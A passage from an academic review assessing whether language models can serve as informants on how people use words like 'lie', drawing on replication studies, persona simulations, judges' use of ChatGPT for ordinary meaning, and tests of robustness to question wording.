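| Gemma 2 27B | 0.39 | 6.07 |

The gap for people was 3.15 in an earlier study, where 22 participants rated 20 of the stories. The gaps for the tuned models range from about half that to nearly double.

Raimondi and colleagues conclude that tuning introduces the effect. They think a base model learns which words occur together without having to make consistent moral judgments, and tuning then rewards consistent ones. But the gaps in the base models could also be small because the models produced numbers that had little to do with the story. Their average ratings were between 3.5 and 5.6 for both good and bad side effects, which fits this explanation too. The same ambiguity would affect any attempt to use a base model to find out how people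 used "lie" in its training text.

### Rules, causes and consent

Almeida and colleagues repeated several experiments with more complicated patterns than the chairman experiment. The table shows the correlation between each model's average answers and people's. Only the correlations for rules, and GPT-4's correlation for causes, are clearly different from zero.

| What respondents judged | GPT-4 | Gemini Pro 1.0 | Claude 2.1 | Llama 2 Chat 70b |
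|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether someone broke a rule | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.59 |
| Whether someone caused an outcome | 0.68 | 0.24 | −0.01 | 0.40 |
| Whether someone gave valid consent | 0.58 | 0.13 | dropped | 0.39 |

The models did best on the rules experiment. In the original, 127 students on an introductory law course in Ireland read about people who violated a rule's wording, its purpose, both or neither. Violating the purpose made the students more likely to say that someone had broken the rule, but only if the purpose was morally good. All four models also gave more weight to good purposes. Their answers varied nearly as much as the students' did, with an average standard deviation of 1.36 against 1.58. This is mildly encouraging for stories like Robert's, because a true but deceptive remark is a bit like conduct that follows a rule's wording but defeats its purpose.

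Even here, GPT-4 may have reached its verdicts differently from the students. The students also rated whether the character had done a bad thing, and these ratings statistically accounted for the difference in their verdicts between good and bad purposes, but GPT-4's ratings did not account for that difference in its own verdicts. Gemini Pro was the only model that matched the students on every such test, although its correlation was much lower.

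In one story from the causation experiment, Billy and Suzy's boss tells Suzy to come in at exactly nine o'clock and forbids Billy to come in at all. Both arrive at nine, and a motion detector goes off because it reacts to more than one person in the room. People agree more strongly that Billy caused this when he was forbidden to be there than when he had permission. If one person is enough to set off the detector, the effect reverses, and people agree less strongly that Billy caused it when he was forbidden to be there than when he had permission.

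The psychologists who designed the experiment think this happens because a broken rule makes people imagine what would have happened if Billy had obeyed it. A detector that needs two people would have stayed silent, but Suzy would still have set off one that needs only one person.

When the detector needed two people to set off the alarm, every model rated Billy more responsible for it if he had broken a rule than if he hadn't. When one person was enough, GPT-4 and Gemini Pro still rated him more responsible if he had broken a rule, whereas people rate him less responsible. Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 leaned toward the human pattern, but the difference in that case was small enough to be due to chance.

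GPT-4's answers had the best overall correlation with people's, but it got the most interesting comparison backwards. This should worry anyone who wants to use a model to study "lie", because the debates about lying also depend on particular comparisons, such as those between pairs of Coleman and Kay's stories. A model could correlate highly with people across all eight stories and still reverse their ranking of one of those pairs.

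In the consent experiment, a character agrees to a medical procedure, to sex or to a police search of a home. She either thinks the decision through, could think it through but doesn't, or isn't capable of doing so. On a seven-point scale, people rated the validity of her consent at 5.98 when she thought it through, 6.38 when she could have but didn't, and 4.78 when she wasn't capable. According to the original study, the standard view among academics is that consent is valid only if it is autonomous. The public apparently cares about whether she could decide autonomously, not whether she did.

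All three models that Almeida and colleagues could analyse rated the careless character's consent as less valid than the careful one's. They dropped Claude 2.1 because it gave no usable answers about sex. This ordering of the two characters fits the academic view better than the public's. The models may have learned it from academic writing, or most writing about consent may suggest it.

Philosophers and the public also differ on deceptive implicature, but there GPT-4 departed from the public in the opposite direction. A model can apparently lean towards the scholars on one word and away from them on another, so good results for "consent" or "cause" would not transfer to "lie". Almeida and colleagues likewise recommend checking agreement concept by concept.

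### One answer where people give several

Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024) named the correct-answer effect in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*. They ran each of 14 studies from Many Labs 2 about 1,000 times on text-davinci-003, a GPT-3.5 model. Many Labs 2 was a project in which laboratories around the world repeated well-known psychology experiments.

Only eight of the fourteen studies could be analysed. In the other six, almost every run gave the same answer to a crucial question, which left too little variation to analyse. One of the six asked whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one person to save five from a runaway trolley. Another offered a choice between fifty dollars and a kiss from a favourite film star.

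In the eight remaining studies, the model reproduced three of the original results (37.5%), while the human laboratories reproduced four. The six studies that nobody could analyse are stronger evidence against using this model in place of people than its replication rate is.

A model can give nearly the same answer on every run and still change it when the answer options are reordered. When Park and colleagues asked the model about its politics, it identified as conservative in 99.6% of runs. When they reversed the order of the options, it identified as liberal in 99.3%. Its answers to questions about moral values leaned right in both cases. Most of the other uniform answers held when the order changed, and when Almeida and colleagues tried the same reversal on GPT-4, it called itself a moderate every time. Still, a researcher who had used only one order would have had a thousand nearly identical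 answers about the model's politics and no sign that they depended on the order of the options.

For a word like "lie", the finding is the share of people who apply it. Turri and Turri found that in stories like Karen's, 94% of people called the statement a lie when it was false and 58% did when it was true. A model that always gave the majority's answer would call it a lie 100% of the time in both cases, and a researcher would conclude that truth makes no difference. In the chairman case, the two human figures fall on opposite sides of 50%, so always giving the majority's answer would exaggerate the effect. Without asking people, the researcher can't tell whether the model has erased an effect or exaggerated one.

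Raising the temperature does not fix this. A model gives each possible answer *i* a score *zᵢ*, and at temperature *T* it picks that answer with a probability proportional to exp(*zᵢ*/*T*). Suppose a model choosing between two answers picks "lied" 99.9% of the time at the default temperature of 1. It would still pick "lied" 99.7% of the time at 1.2, the setting that Almeida and colleagues used for GPT-4, and 97% of the time at 2, the highest setting for that model. Lowering the share to 58% would take a temperature of about 21, which would also lower every other 99.9% answer to 58%, whatever people think about the question. In practice, the answers become unusable long before that. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* (2025) reports that higher temperatures already produce fewer usable samples.

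Even if a model output "lied" in exactly 58% of runs, that would not show that 58% of speakers use the word that way. A model's answers vary between runs because of random sampling, while people's answers vary because they have different habits of speech or read the story differently.

### Asking a model to play many people

A single model can also give varied answers if it impersonates different respondents. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, tried this with a survey of more than 500 physicists and philosophers of science. Respondents said how far they agreed with 30 statements about scientific realism, roughly the view that successful science describes the world as it really is. The statements include "Electrons exist" and "Physicists discover imperceptible objects". For each human respondent, the researchers created a persona reflecting that person's background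 and beliefs, and had the model answer in that role.

On average, the personas' answers were within a few percent of the human ones. The personas were slightly less inclined towards realism than people were, and their answers to related statements were considerably more coherent.

In their reply, *Simulated Coherence, Absent Minds*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2025) call the risk in this method "confirmation through construction". If a researcher writes someone's outlook into the prompt and the model's answers reflect it, she has mostly got back what she put in. They also argue that a model produces consistent text as a by-product of prediction, whereas a person becomes consistent by noticing conflicts between her views and working through them.

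The circularity objection is a good one, and it applies to honesty words. A model given the persona of a philosopher who believes that lies must be false will deny that Katerina lied about being sick, but its answer won't be evidence of how English speakers use "lie". Personas with only an age, a home town and a job would be a fairer test. But in the one case where Park and colleagues varied such demographic details, the model's uniform answer didn't change.

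Much of the reply concerns whether the answers come from real thought or introspection. That matters less for an informant. A linguist can learn from a speaker who has never reflected on what "lie" means and can't explain her judgments, as long as those judgments match how people talk.

The models' extra coherence, however, matters more than either side suggests. People's answers about Karen and about deceptive implicatures were far from consistent. These people may have been confused, or the concept itself may be untidy, but either way a model that leaves out the inconsistencies is a worse guide to how people use the word.

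### Repeating experiments by the hundred

The idea of replacing participants with models gained support in 2023, when GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with people's ratings. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes this result before arguing against the idea. If the scenarios range from harmless to horrific, though, a model can achieve a high correlation by getting the broad ranking right. Experiments usually depend on much smaller differences, often between two versions of one story.

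Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, looked at differences of this kind by repeating 154 experiments from psychology and management journals with GPT-4. The model reproduced 76% of the main effects and 47% of the interactions. A main effect is the difference that one feature makes, such as whether Karen's statement is true. An interaction occurs when the difference made by one feature depends on another. For example, Billy's disobedience raises or lowers his share of the causation depending on the type of detector.

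Cui and colleagues' most quoted figure, 19.44%, is easy to misread. It is the share of main effects (97 of 499) for which the original human effect fell inside the 95% confidence interval around GPT-4's result. That interval is the range of effect sizes reasonably compatible with the data.

| Where the original human effect fell | Number of effects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Inside GPT-4's interval | 97 | 19.44% |
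| Below it (GPT-4's effect was larger) | 257 | 51.50% |
| Above it (GPT-4's effect was smaller) | 145 | 29.06% |

A result can miss the original effect size and still point in the right direction, so GPT-4 did not necessarily get four out of five experiments wrong. The right benchmark is also about 83% rather than 95%, because the original estimates contain sampling error too. That is the share of original effects that should have fallen inside the new intervals if people had retaken every experiment in samples of the same size and nothing about people had changed.

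Some of the drop from 83% to 19% occurred because GPT-4 exaggerated effects. The average effect, measured as a correlation, was 0.32 for GPT-4 and 0.24 for people. GPT-4's intervals were also narrower than the original ones in 97% of cases, which made misses more likely. Cui and colleagues attribute the narrowness to GPT-4's unusually uniform answers. The narrow intervals mostly reflect one model repeating itself rather than a precise estimate of an effect in a population.

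GPT-4's answers also produced significant results for 71.6% of the main effects that had not been significant in the original experiments with people. Cui and colleagues later extended the project to 156 experiments and added Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The three models reproduced 73% to 81% of main effects and 46% to 63% of interactions, and they produced significant results in 68% to 83% of cases where the original result was null.

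Some of those could be real effects that the human studies were too noisy to detect. *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models* gives this reading some support, since its models seldom reproduced findings that had failed to replicate with people. But null results are important in research on lying. In the peanut story, for example, Frida's allergy made no significant difference to the lie judgments. If a model did show a difference there, the results of Cui and colleagues give us little reason to believe that the human study had missed a real effect.

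GPT-4's odds of reproducing an experiment were a little over half as high when the experiment involved ethics, and lower still when it involved race. Cui and colleagues suspect this is because developers try to keep models from saying anything controversial. Questions about the word "lie" are closely tied to ethics, so they may be affected too.

### Newer models

Most of these models are now several generations old, and few philosophical surveys have been repeated with models from 2025 or 2026. Experimental philosophers are discussing the method. The Experimental Philosophy Blog lists a January 2025 workshop talk by Ethan Landes and Justin Sytsma called "LLM Simulated Data – The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly". *How different LLMs answered PhilPapers 2020 survey*, an informal forum post, reports five models' answers to a well-known survey of professional philosophers. One model answered that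 it would push a man off a footbridge to save others, but the post gives only one answer per model, so it doesn't show whether the model would answer the same way again.

The best evidence on recent models comes from a survey about instant noodles. In *Beyond Averages*, Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026) used unreleased data from a 2010 Korean shopping experiment, so the models are unlikely to have seen the results in training. Participants had looked at 12 promotions, such as coupons and free gifts, and said whether they would buy any noodles, which brand and how many packs. Ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered the same questions as shoppers with matching demographic profiles.

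Several models came close to the actual share of people who chose each brand, but models did badly on the other two questions. Four models answered that they would buy noodles under every promotion. About 95% of people had said yes, so these models were off by only about five points on average, but as with the chairman's story, they turned a large majority into unanimity.

For the number of packs, Moon and colleagues compared the models with a crude forecast that ignored the promotion and always predicted the overall distribution of human answers. Every model matched human answers less closely than this forecast did. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was more than twice as far from human answers as the forecast was, even though its average answers rose and fell across the promotions much as people's did.

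Asking the models to reason before answering made the spread of their answers less like that of human answers. This could be a problem for work on "lie", because reasoning about a story may just make a model more certain of one answer, without making it a better informant.

The results are more encouraging for researchers who only want to know an effect's direction. *Using AI to replicate human experimental results* (2025) describes repeating experiments on manner-of-motion verbs with a language model. Apart from some small nuances, the model's answers would have led the researchers to the same conclusions as those of their human participants. For "lie", a model's answers might similarly suggest that Robert's remark is less of a lie than an outright falsehood, yet be useless for estimating how many people would call the remark a lie. Correcting the model's answers with a sample of human ones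 might improve that estimate.

### Could a model's judgment be better than people's?

So far, every departure from human answers has counted as an error by the model. *Philosophical Significance of Artificial Intuitions* describes a "non-predictive" use of models, in which such departures need not be errors. Philosophers consult intuitions about imaginary cases to learn about free will or knowledge, but people misunderstand the cases, and irrelevant details influence their answers. If models come to be free of these faults, their responses could deserve more weight than people's, even where they fail to predict what people would say.

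Its test case is free will, where the human data have these problems. *Do People Think That Free Will Is Incompatible with Determinism?* (Knobe 2025) describes a universe in which whatever happened before completely causes everything that happens. If Mia has a bagel for breakfast there, the causes go back to the beginning of the universe. The question is whether anyone in that universe can be morally responsible for anything.

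People's answers depend on how a question is framed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experimental Philosophy* describes an effect that Shaun Nichols and Knobe reported in 2007: people are more willing to hold someone responsible when they read about a particular person's wrongdoing than when they consider the question in the abstract. Many also misunderstand determinism. Some think it means that a person's desires and decisions make no difference to what she does, but her decisions could be among the causes.

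The models understood the deterministic stories better than people did. But they were highly sensitive to framing and question order, the kind of irrelevant factors that were not supposed to affect them. The paper concludes that they would need substantial technical improvement before they could be reliable sources of philosophical intuitions.

Inarimori, in *Philosophical Intuitions in the Free Will Debate*, also argues that a model free of human biases and misunderstandings could produce intuitions worth more than people's. But he thinks the free will debate should rely on ordinary people's intuitions, once researchers have corrected for their misunderstandings. Philosophers' intuitions can't settle it, however reliable they are, because the debate began with philosophers whose intuitions conflict.

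With "lie", it helps to separate understanding a story from judging whether the speaker lied. A model could well be better than the average participant at tracking what Karen believed and what turned out to be true. Research on lying has been hampered by stories that left the speaker's intention unclear and answer options that participants misread, so a model that noticed such problems in advance would be useful.

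It is harder to see how a model's verdict on what counts as a lie could be better than the majority's. One can argue that most people have missed the truth about free will. But if 58% of English speakers who fully understand Karen's story call her true statement a lie, that is the fact about descriptive usage, and a model's disagreement with them doesn't reveal a deeper one. The model's definition might be more useful for ethics, but it would need supporting arguments, just as a philosopher's would.

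## Tests of models on word meaning against native speakers

Many American judges interpret statutes and contracts by their ordinary meaning, which is what a competent speaker without legal training would take the text to mean. To determine it, they usually rely on dictionaries and their own sense of the language, and occasionally on surveys or searches of large collections of text. During one Supreme Court argument, Chief Justice John Roberts suggested that the most useful method might be to ask 100 ordinary speakers. In 2024 a federal judge consulted ChatGPT, and in the debate that followed, researchers tested models' judgments about words against those of native speakers.

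### The case for asking a model

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.*, a child was hurt on an in-ground trampoline, and the contractor who had installed it had insurance that covered claims arising from "landscaping". Judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the word's ordinary meaning. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) quotes the answer, which defines landscaping as altering the visible features of land for aesthetic or practical purposes, for example by planting trees or installing paths and fences. Newsom described the experiment in a concurring opinion, which gives one judge's reasons and doesn't bind other courts. Later that year, in *United States v. Deleon*, he asked about "physically restrained", a phrase in the sentencing rules. The court had to decide whether threatening someone with a gun counts as physically restraining him.

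Newsom argues mainly that models have learned from an enormous range of text, "from the highest-minded to the lowest", including doctoral dissertations, gossip magazines and comment threads (quoted in Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2026, *Prompting from the bench*). He concludes that models can usefully predict how ordinary people use words. Corbo also lists some practical advantages. A judge can publish the exact question and answer, whereas judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. Surveys would be more direct evidence, but courts lack the time and money to run one whenever a word is in dispute.

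Newsom also warned that models make things up and may miss the usage of people who write little online. When he asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described a sled and left out the regional sense, a stocking cap. He worried that lawyers would try different prompts until one gave the answer they wanted. In *Deleon* he made the more modest claim that models could play a "valuable auxiliary role" alongside tools such as dictionaries.

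In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), the law professors Yonathan Arbel and David Hoffman defend using models to interpret contracts. According to *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), Arbel and Hoffman hold that models can find ordinary meaning in context, measure how ambiguous a text is, and fill gaps in an agreement. They think a model doesn't have to be perfect, only harder to misuse than the alternatives.

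Engel and McAdams (2024), in *Asking GPT for the Ordinary Meaning of Statutory Terms*, tested whether a model's answers resemble people's. They used an old puzzle from legal philosophy about whether a rule that says "No vehicles in the park" bans bicycles. Kevin Tobia had asked more than 2,800 English speakers whether buses, bicycles, skateboards and other objects are vehicles. Engel and McAdams put the same question to GPT-3.5 Turbo and ran every prompt 100 times, because they think a spread of replies is better evidence than the model's single best answer.

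Engel and McAdams tried four ways of asking GPT: a direct copy of the survey, a prompt to reason step by step, and two versions of what they call a belief prompt, one answered with a percentage and the other on a rating scale. The rating-scale version worked best. They conclude that, with the right prompting, GPT "very cheaply provides useful data", but warn that the wrong methods produce "a form of junk science".

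This result is encouraging, but the researchers could tell which prompt was right only because they already had the human answers. Someone studying a new word would need some reason to think the prompt that worked for "vehicle" would work for that word too.

### Nine wordings of one question

Purushothama and colleagues argue that a model must meet two conditions to be used as evidence of ordinary meaning. Its answers must stay the same when the question is trivially reworded, and they must approximate the judgments of ordinary readers. In *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026), James Grimmelmann and two coauthors similarly distinguish between whether models answer consistently and whether their answers measure ordinary meaning. Neither condition is enough alone. For example, a program that printed "lied" after every story would meet the first condition but provide no evidence of how people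 use the word.

To test both conditions, Purushothama and colleagues used 138 short insurance scenarios that Waldon and others had written for a 2023 study. In one, Steve's policy covers his car and any "car accessories", and a minor accident damages the GPS unit inside the car. More than 1,300 native English speakers in the United States had judged whether claims like this were covered, choosing yes, no or "can't decide". Each scenario had about 30 judgments.

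Purushothama and colleagues then asked 15 models about each scenario, using nine wordings of the same question. The table shows the nine wordings for a scenario in which Karen tells a neighbour that her children did not swim in his pool. She thinks they did, but they did not.

| Wording | Question about Karen | Answer that means she lied |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Did Karen lie, yes or no? | Yes |
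| No/yes | Did Karen lie, no or yes? | Yes |
| Negation | Did Karen not lie, yes or no? | No |
| Agreement | Do you agree with the statement "Karen lied"? | Yes |
| Agreement with negation | Do you agree with the statement "Karen did not lie"? | No |
| Disagreement | Do you disagree with the statement "Karen lied"? | No |
| Disagreement with negation | Do you disagree with the statement "Karen did not lie"? | Yes |
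| Options | A. Karen lied. B. Karen did not lie. | A |
| Options flipped | A. Karen did not lie. B. Karen lied. | B |

The researchers did not collect repeated answers. They read off the probability that the model gave to each possible first word of its reply. For the yes/no wording, they added up the probabilities of "yes", "Yes" and "YES" to get p(covered), and did the same with "no" to get p(not covered). The two need not add up to 1, because some of the probability goes to other words. The measure of the model's judgment is the difference between them:

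Δ = p(covered) − p(not covered)

Δ runs from −1 (certainly not covered) to 1 (certainly covered). If the model matched people perfectly, the share of people answering "covered" would be 0.5 + 0.5Δ, so people would split evenly at Δ = 0 and all answer "covered" at Δ = 1.

Karen's case shows how demanding this is. Her kind of statement was called a lie by 94% of people when it was false and by 58% when it was true. To match them, a model would need a Δ of 0.88 for the false statement and 0.16 for the true one under all nine wordings.

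### How the models did

Purushothama and colleagues measured how closely the models matched people using R², the proportion of the variation in human answers that a straight-line fit on a model's Δ values accounts for. The table gives the best R² for some of the models across all wordings. The last column shows how often Δ then predicted what most people said.

| Model | Scenarios (of 138) with the same verdict under at least seven wordings | Best R² | Human majority predicted |
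|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 125 | 0.60 | 83% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, tuned | 80 | 0.52 | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 37 | 0.25 | 69% |
| Ministral 8B, tuned | 49 | 0.27 | 69% |
| GPT-2 medium | 5 | 0.01 | 62% |
| Always answering "covered" | | | 61% |

In 2,061 of the 2,070 combinations of a model and a scenario, the model's verdict was "covered" under at least one wording and "not covered" under at least one other. This doesn't mean that the models changed their interpretation of "accessory" or "landscaping" 2,061 times, because a program that answered "yes" or "A" to everything would also give conflicting verdicts. Going by the table about Karen, its verdict would be "lied" under five wordings and "did not lie" under four, whatever the story. The smallest tuned Llama model split 5–4 on 129 of the 138 scenarios, just as such a program would. Purushothama and colleagues compare three of the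 15 models to stopped clocks because each gave a single verdict for all 138 scenarios under the plain yes/no wording.

GPT-4 was much more consistent. It gave the same verdict under all nine wordings in only five scenarios, but under at least seven wordings in 125 scenarios. The most problematic wordings were the two with "disagree", the one asking for agreement with a negated statement, and the first list of options. Without those four, GPT-4 was fully consistent in two thirds of the scenarios, compared with about a third for all the models together. The plain yes/no question was the most reliable, producing the minority verdict in 9% of the combinations, compared with 61% for "Do you disagree…?". Researchers who study lying usually ask the plain question, so they may avoid the worst of this inconsistency.

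The study also has no human baseline for robustness, because people saw only one wording. Many of them would surely have trouble with "Do you disagree with the statement 'Karen did not lie'?", and a bare "no" in reply to "Did Karen not lie?" is ambiguous in English. A fairer standard would be that rewording a question changes a model's answers no more than it changes people's. Some of the models would still fail it badly. For the tuned Llama 70B, the share of "covered" verdicts shifted by 46 percentage points when the researchers added "not" to the statement it had to agree with. Under some negative wordings, models' answers went in the opposite direction to people's, as if the "not" weren't there.

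The match with human judgment was moderate at best. GPT-4's R² was 0.60 (a correlation of about 0.77), and it was lower with other wordings. The fitted line is also much flatter than the ideal one. When GPT-4 put all its probability on "covered", the line predicts that about 83% of people would agree, and when it put all its probability on "not covered", that about 31% would still say "covered". So GPT-4 tended to give near-certain answers to questions that divide people, much as models did with the philosophy surveys.

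GPT-4 was confidently wrong in one scenario. Belinda, a sculptor, fills her bathtub with paint to dip her sculptures in. The tub cracks, and the paint seeps through the floor and ruins her walls. Her policy covers damage from a sudden flow of water if it has an "internal source", such as a burst pipe. GPT-4's Δ was 0.85, which would match people perfectly if about 93% of them thought she was covered, but only 17% did. Perhaps GPT-4 was responding to "internal source", the phrase it was prompted to consider, while people noticed that paint isn't water.

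The 83% figure is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the human answers to choose the value of Δ at which a prediction switched from "not covered" to "covered". But when opinion is closely divided, the majority in a sample of 30 people can easily differ from the majority in the population, so some of the misses may be due to chance. Eric Martínez got similar numbers with items from real court cases. Purushothama and colleagues report that GPT-4 agreed with the majority of laypeople on 78% of his items, and on 83% of those where the majority was clear.

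The researchers draw opposite lessons from these numbers. Purushothama and colleagues think a tool that is wrong about one time in six defeats its purpose. In *Traditional and Computational Canons*, Martínez finds that flagship models predict linguistic consensus about as well as human judges, though no better. That comparison is the right one for a judge who would otherwise rely on her own intuition, but it is less relevant to a researcher studying "lie", who can usually just ask a few hundred people.

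### Paraphrases and leading questions

Nine fixed templates cover only a few of the ways to ask a question. Jonathan Choi took five contract scenarios from Arbel and Hoffman's article and had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 paraphrases of each. According to Purushothama and colleagues, he found that responses depended considerably on wording across models and training methods, although some of the paraphrases changed more than the phrasing.

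*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) objects that Choi reports how widely the models' answers spread, not how often the verdict changes. The objection is fair in a courtroom, because if the probability of "covered" varies between 60% and 95% across paraphrases, the policyholder wins every time. But for someone who wants to know what share of speakers would call Karen's statement a lie, a range that wide is a serious problem even if the verdict never changes.

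Waldon and colleagues looked for wordings that would bias a chatbot's answer. They started from Newsom's two questions, about "landscaping" and "physically restrained", and showed that extremely subtle changes could lead chatbots to opposite conclusions. They worry that a judge could bias the answer this way without noticing. Because they searched for such prompts deliberately, their study shows that the prompts exist but does not measure how often a user would write one by accident. They recommend that judges never ask a chatbot directly what a legal text means, but think that judges could use one to look for arguments they have overlooked.

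The same thing could easily happen with lying. A researcher might ask, "Did Karen really lie, given that her children hadn't been in the pool?" The researcher might think this only reminds the respondent of the facts, but the wording suggests that truth matters. Wording can sway people too, as the dispute over Jacob and the grocery store showed. A survey can detect this by giving different wordings to different groups, and models also need to be tested with different wordings.

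### Newer models

The models that Purushothama and colleagues tested all date from 2024 or earlier. GPT-2 dates from 2019, their version of GPT-4 from June 2023, and the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Gemma and Ministral models were small or mid-sized even when they came out. None was a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering. This was partly deliberate. Newsom's argument is about the quantity of training text, so the researchers mostly chose base models and models with little tuning. Their results are therefore stronger evidence against that argument than against current chatbots.

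In a follow-up, Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026) collected new human judgments on similar insurance scenarios and tested GPT-5 with and without reasoning. According to Purushothama and colleagues' summary, GPT-5 with reasoning gave fairly stable answers when the wording changed, but those answers still did not correlate well with people's. This is probably the most important result for anyone who wants to use a current model as an informant, because a model that gives the same answer however the question is worded may still differ consistently from the public.

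Other recent papers report similar results on robustness. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026), even a little reasoning made GPT-5.4 considerably more consistent across equivalent versions of a logic problem, though failures remained on the longest problems. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* tests three frontier models on legal questions written by experts and on the same questions in the words of calm or distressed laypeople. The phrasing hardly affected one model's performance but did affect that of at least one other.

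The evidence on agreement with people is more mixed. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compares models with people on 25 questions about what is reasonable in legal situations. The models' answers were broadly in line with people's but more uniform, and more favourable to governments and companies. On 19 questions, the models' answers were significantly higher or lower than people's. Most of these differences were moderate, but on a question about detaining immigrants, the model's answer was higher in 94% of all possible model-person pairs.

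A newer model can also match people's judgments less closely than an older and much smaller one. *Presupposition and Reasoning in Conditionals* (2026) tests judgments about presuppositions, the assumptions built into a sentence. When context was provided, the judgments of the small models Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B correlated modestly with people's (0.38 and 0.30), while GPT-5's had no significant correlation. Presuppositions matter for lying because a speaker can deceive with them, as in the earlier example "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?".

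### From "landscaping" to "lie"

The results on robustness probably carry over to "lie" better than the results on agreement with people. A model that mishandles "not" or tends to pick option A will do so whether the question is about trampolines or lies. If reasoning has largely fixed these errors for insurance questions, it has probably helped with simple stories about lying too. A researcher can check this without human participants by comparing a model's answers across wordings.

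The insurance study's findings on agreement with people are harder to apply to words like "lie". To decide whether Belinda is covered, a reader has to apply the whole clause, including the policy's own definition, and may draw on what she knows about insurance. "Did Karen lie?" tests the use of a word more directly. The prompts in the insurance study also told models to consider how "ordinary speakers of English" would understand the key term, whereas people simply said whether they thought the claim was covered. This difference could matter a lot with "lie", because philosophers have argued for centuries about what lying is, as they haven't about "landscaping". A model asked how people understand "lie" might base its answer on the many published definitions, when the researcher wanted it to apply the word as people do.

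Calling something a lie also accuses someone, whereas most terms in the insurance scenarios are about things like broken glass, storm damage and leaking pipes. A few do involve someone's state of mind or conduct, such as "deliberate", "accidental" and "malicious people or vandals". Developers have strong reasons to train a model to take a particular view of dishonesty, but little reason to do so for broken glass. But people use "lie" often and in all kinds of writing, so a model has far more examples to learn from than for "ground heave", another term in the scenarios. It is hard to say in advance which of these effects is larger.

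One of the three studies in Arbel's *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) tests how a lie affects whether people think someone has consented. An essential lie is roughly one about what the person is agreeing to, while a material lie is about something else that matters to her decision. People see more consent after a material lie than after an essential one, and the models reproduced this pattern. Across the three studies, the models' answers were closer to the public's view than to legal doctrine, though they often made effects larger or smaller than they were among people. In the earlier experiment on medical procedures, sex and police searches, by contrast, models leaned towards the academic view of consent. Arbel's study of lies takes it as given that someone lied, so it doesn't test where models draw the line between lying and misleading.

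The legal debate is mostly about whether a word applies to a case, because a court has to decide whether the contractor is covered. Research on "lie" also has to measure what share of people would apply the word. With about 30 answers per scenario, as in the insurance data, the margin of error on the 58% for Karen's true statement would be roughly 18 percentage points either way, which is too wide to show whether a model that answered 45% or 70% was wrong. A proper test would need several hundred people per story and would have to vary the wording for people as well as for models.

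## Is the model repeating what it has read?

Suppose a model matched several hundred people on every story about lying, however the researcher worded the question. A sceptic could still point out that people wrote the text the model learned from, and that some of this text is about lying. On this view the match is circular, because the model only returns what people put in. The objection has four premises:

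1. A model's verdict on whether someone lied comes from its training text.
2. That text includes definitions of lying, arguments about them, and published survey stories with their results.
3. The verdict therefore repeats those definitions, arguments and results.
4. A repetition of what people have written is not evidence of how they use a word.

If all four hold, a model's verdict is not evidence of how people use "lie".

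Premise 1 is close to true if "training text" includes the tuning stage. But a verdict can come from the training text without appearing in it. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) contrasts language models with an imaginary machine that converses by looking up every input in a giant table of possible exchanges. Models memorise some passages word for word, but they can memorise only a limited amount, and they also produce text that appears nowhere in their training data.

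Premise 2 is almost certainly true, but premise 3 doesn't follow from the first two, because the training text also contains a vast number of sentences in which people accuse someone of lying, or deny having lied, without discussing the word. If a verdict reflects those sentences, premise 4 fails too, since a record of people using a word is about the best evidence of how it is used.

Information theory helps to state what is left of the objection. Let *U* be the facts about usage, *T* everything the developers trained the model on, and *V* the model's verdict. If usage can influence the verdict only through the training material, then

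I(*U*; *V*) ≤ I(*U*; *T*)

where I(*U*; *V*) is the amount of information that the verdict carries about usage. So a verdict can't be more informative than the training material, but it could still be very informative. It is worthless only to a researcher who already has whatever the verdict is based on. If a model's answers come from the ratings that Wiegmann and colleagues published, for instance, someone who has read their paper learns nothing from them.

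### Three possible sources

In an invented example, Tessa's housemate asks whether she has paid the electricity bill. She hasn't, and she doesn't want to admit it. "I was on the company's website last night," she says. This is true, but she was only looking up its phone number. The housemate concludes, as Tessa intended, that she has paid.

A model's verdict on Tessa might reflect how people use "lie" in ordinary text. When the final demand arrives, the housemate might write to a friend that Tessa lied about the bill, or that Tessa let her think it was paid. Perhaps most people in her position would write "lied". An informant on descriptive usage should reflect how often they use each description.

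The model's verdict might instead reflect what people have written about the word "lie". Tessa said something true and believed it, so she did not lie by the dictionary definition or the one most philosophers accept. But in a forum dispute, someone would probably reply that a lie by omission is still a lie.

The answer might instead come from published vignettes, in which case it would depend on which one Tessa's story most resembled. If the closest match was the hotel manager's "I own one car", the answer would be that Tessa lied, but if it was "I believe that he has a girlfriend", which scored much lower, the answer would be that she didn't.

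Philosophers call the difference between the first two sources the use-mention distinction. "Tessa lied to me" uses the word "lie" to say something about Tessa, while "a lie is a false statement" mentions it to say something about the word.

A "no" about Tessa would suggest that the model relied on definitions. A "yes" is harder to interpret, because it would match both ordinary use and most of the published ratings. GPT-4 probably did not rely mainly on definitions, since it called remarks like Tessa's lies more often than people did. It is also unlikely to have relied on published ratings, because it came out before the survey that supplied the stories and the human answers. However, some of the stories may have appeared in earlier papers, and later versions of GPT-4 had newer training text.

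### Using the word and talking about it

Purushothama and colleagues think that when a model gives a plausible answer to a question about meaning, it probably draws mostly on what people say about language rather than on how they use it. Waldon and colleagues make the same argument and point out that some of what people say about language is poor. For example, someone on a forum for English learners wrongly wrote that "any" should always come before a singular noun, which would rule out "I have not eaten any blueberries". Answers like this probably end up in training text.

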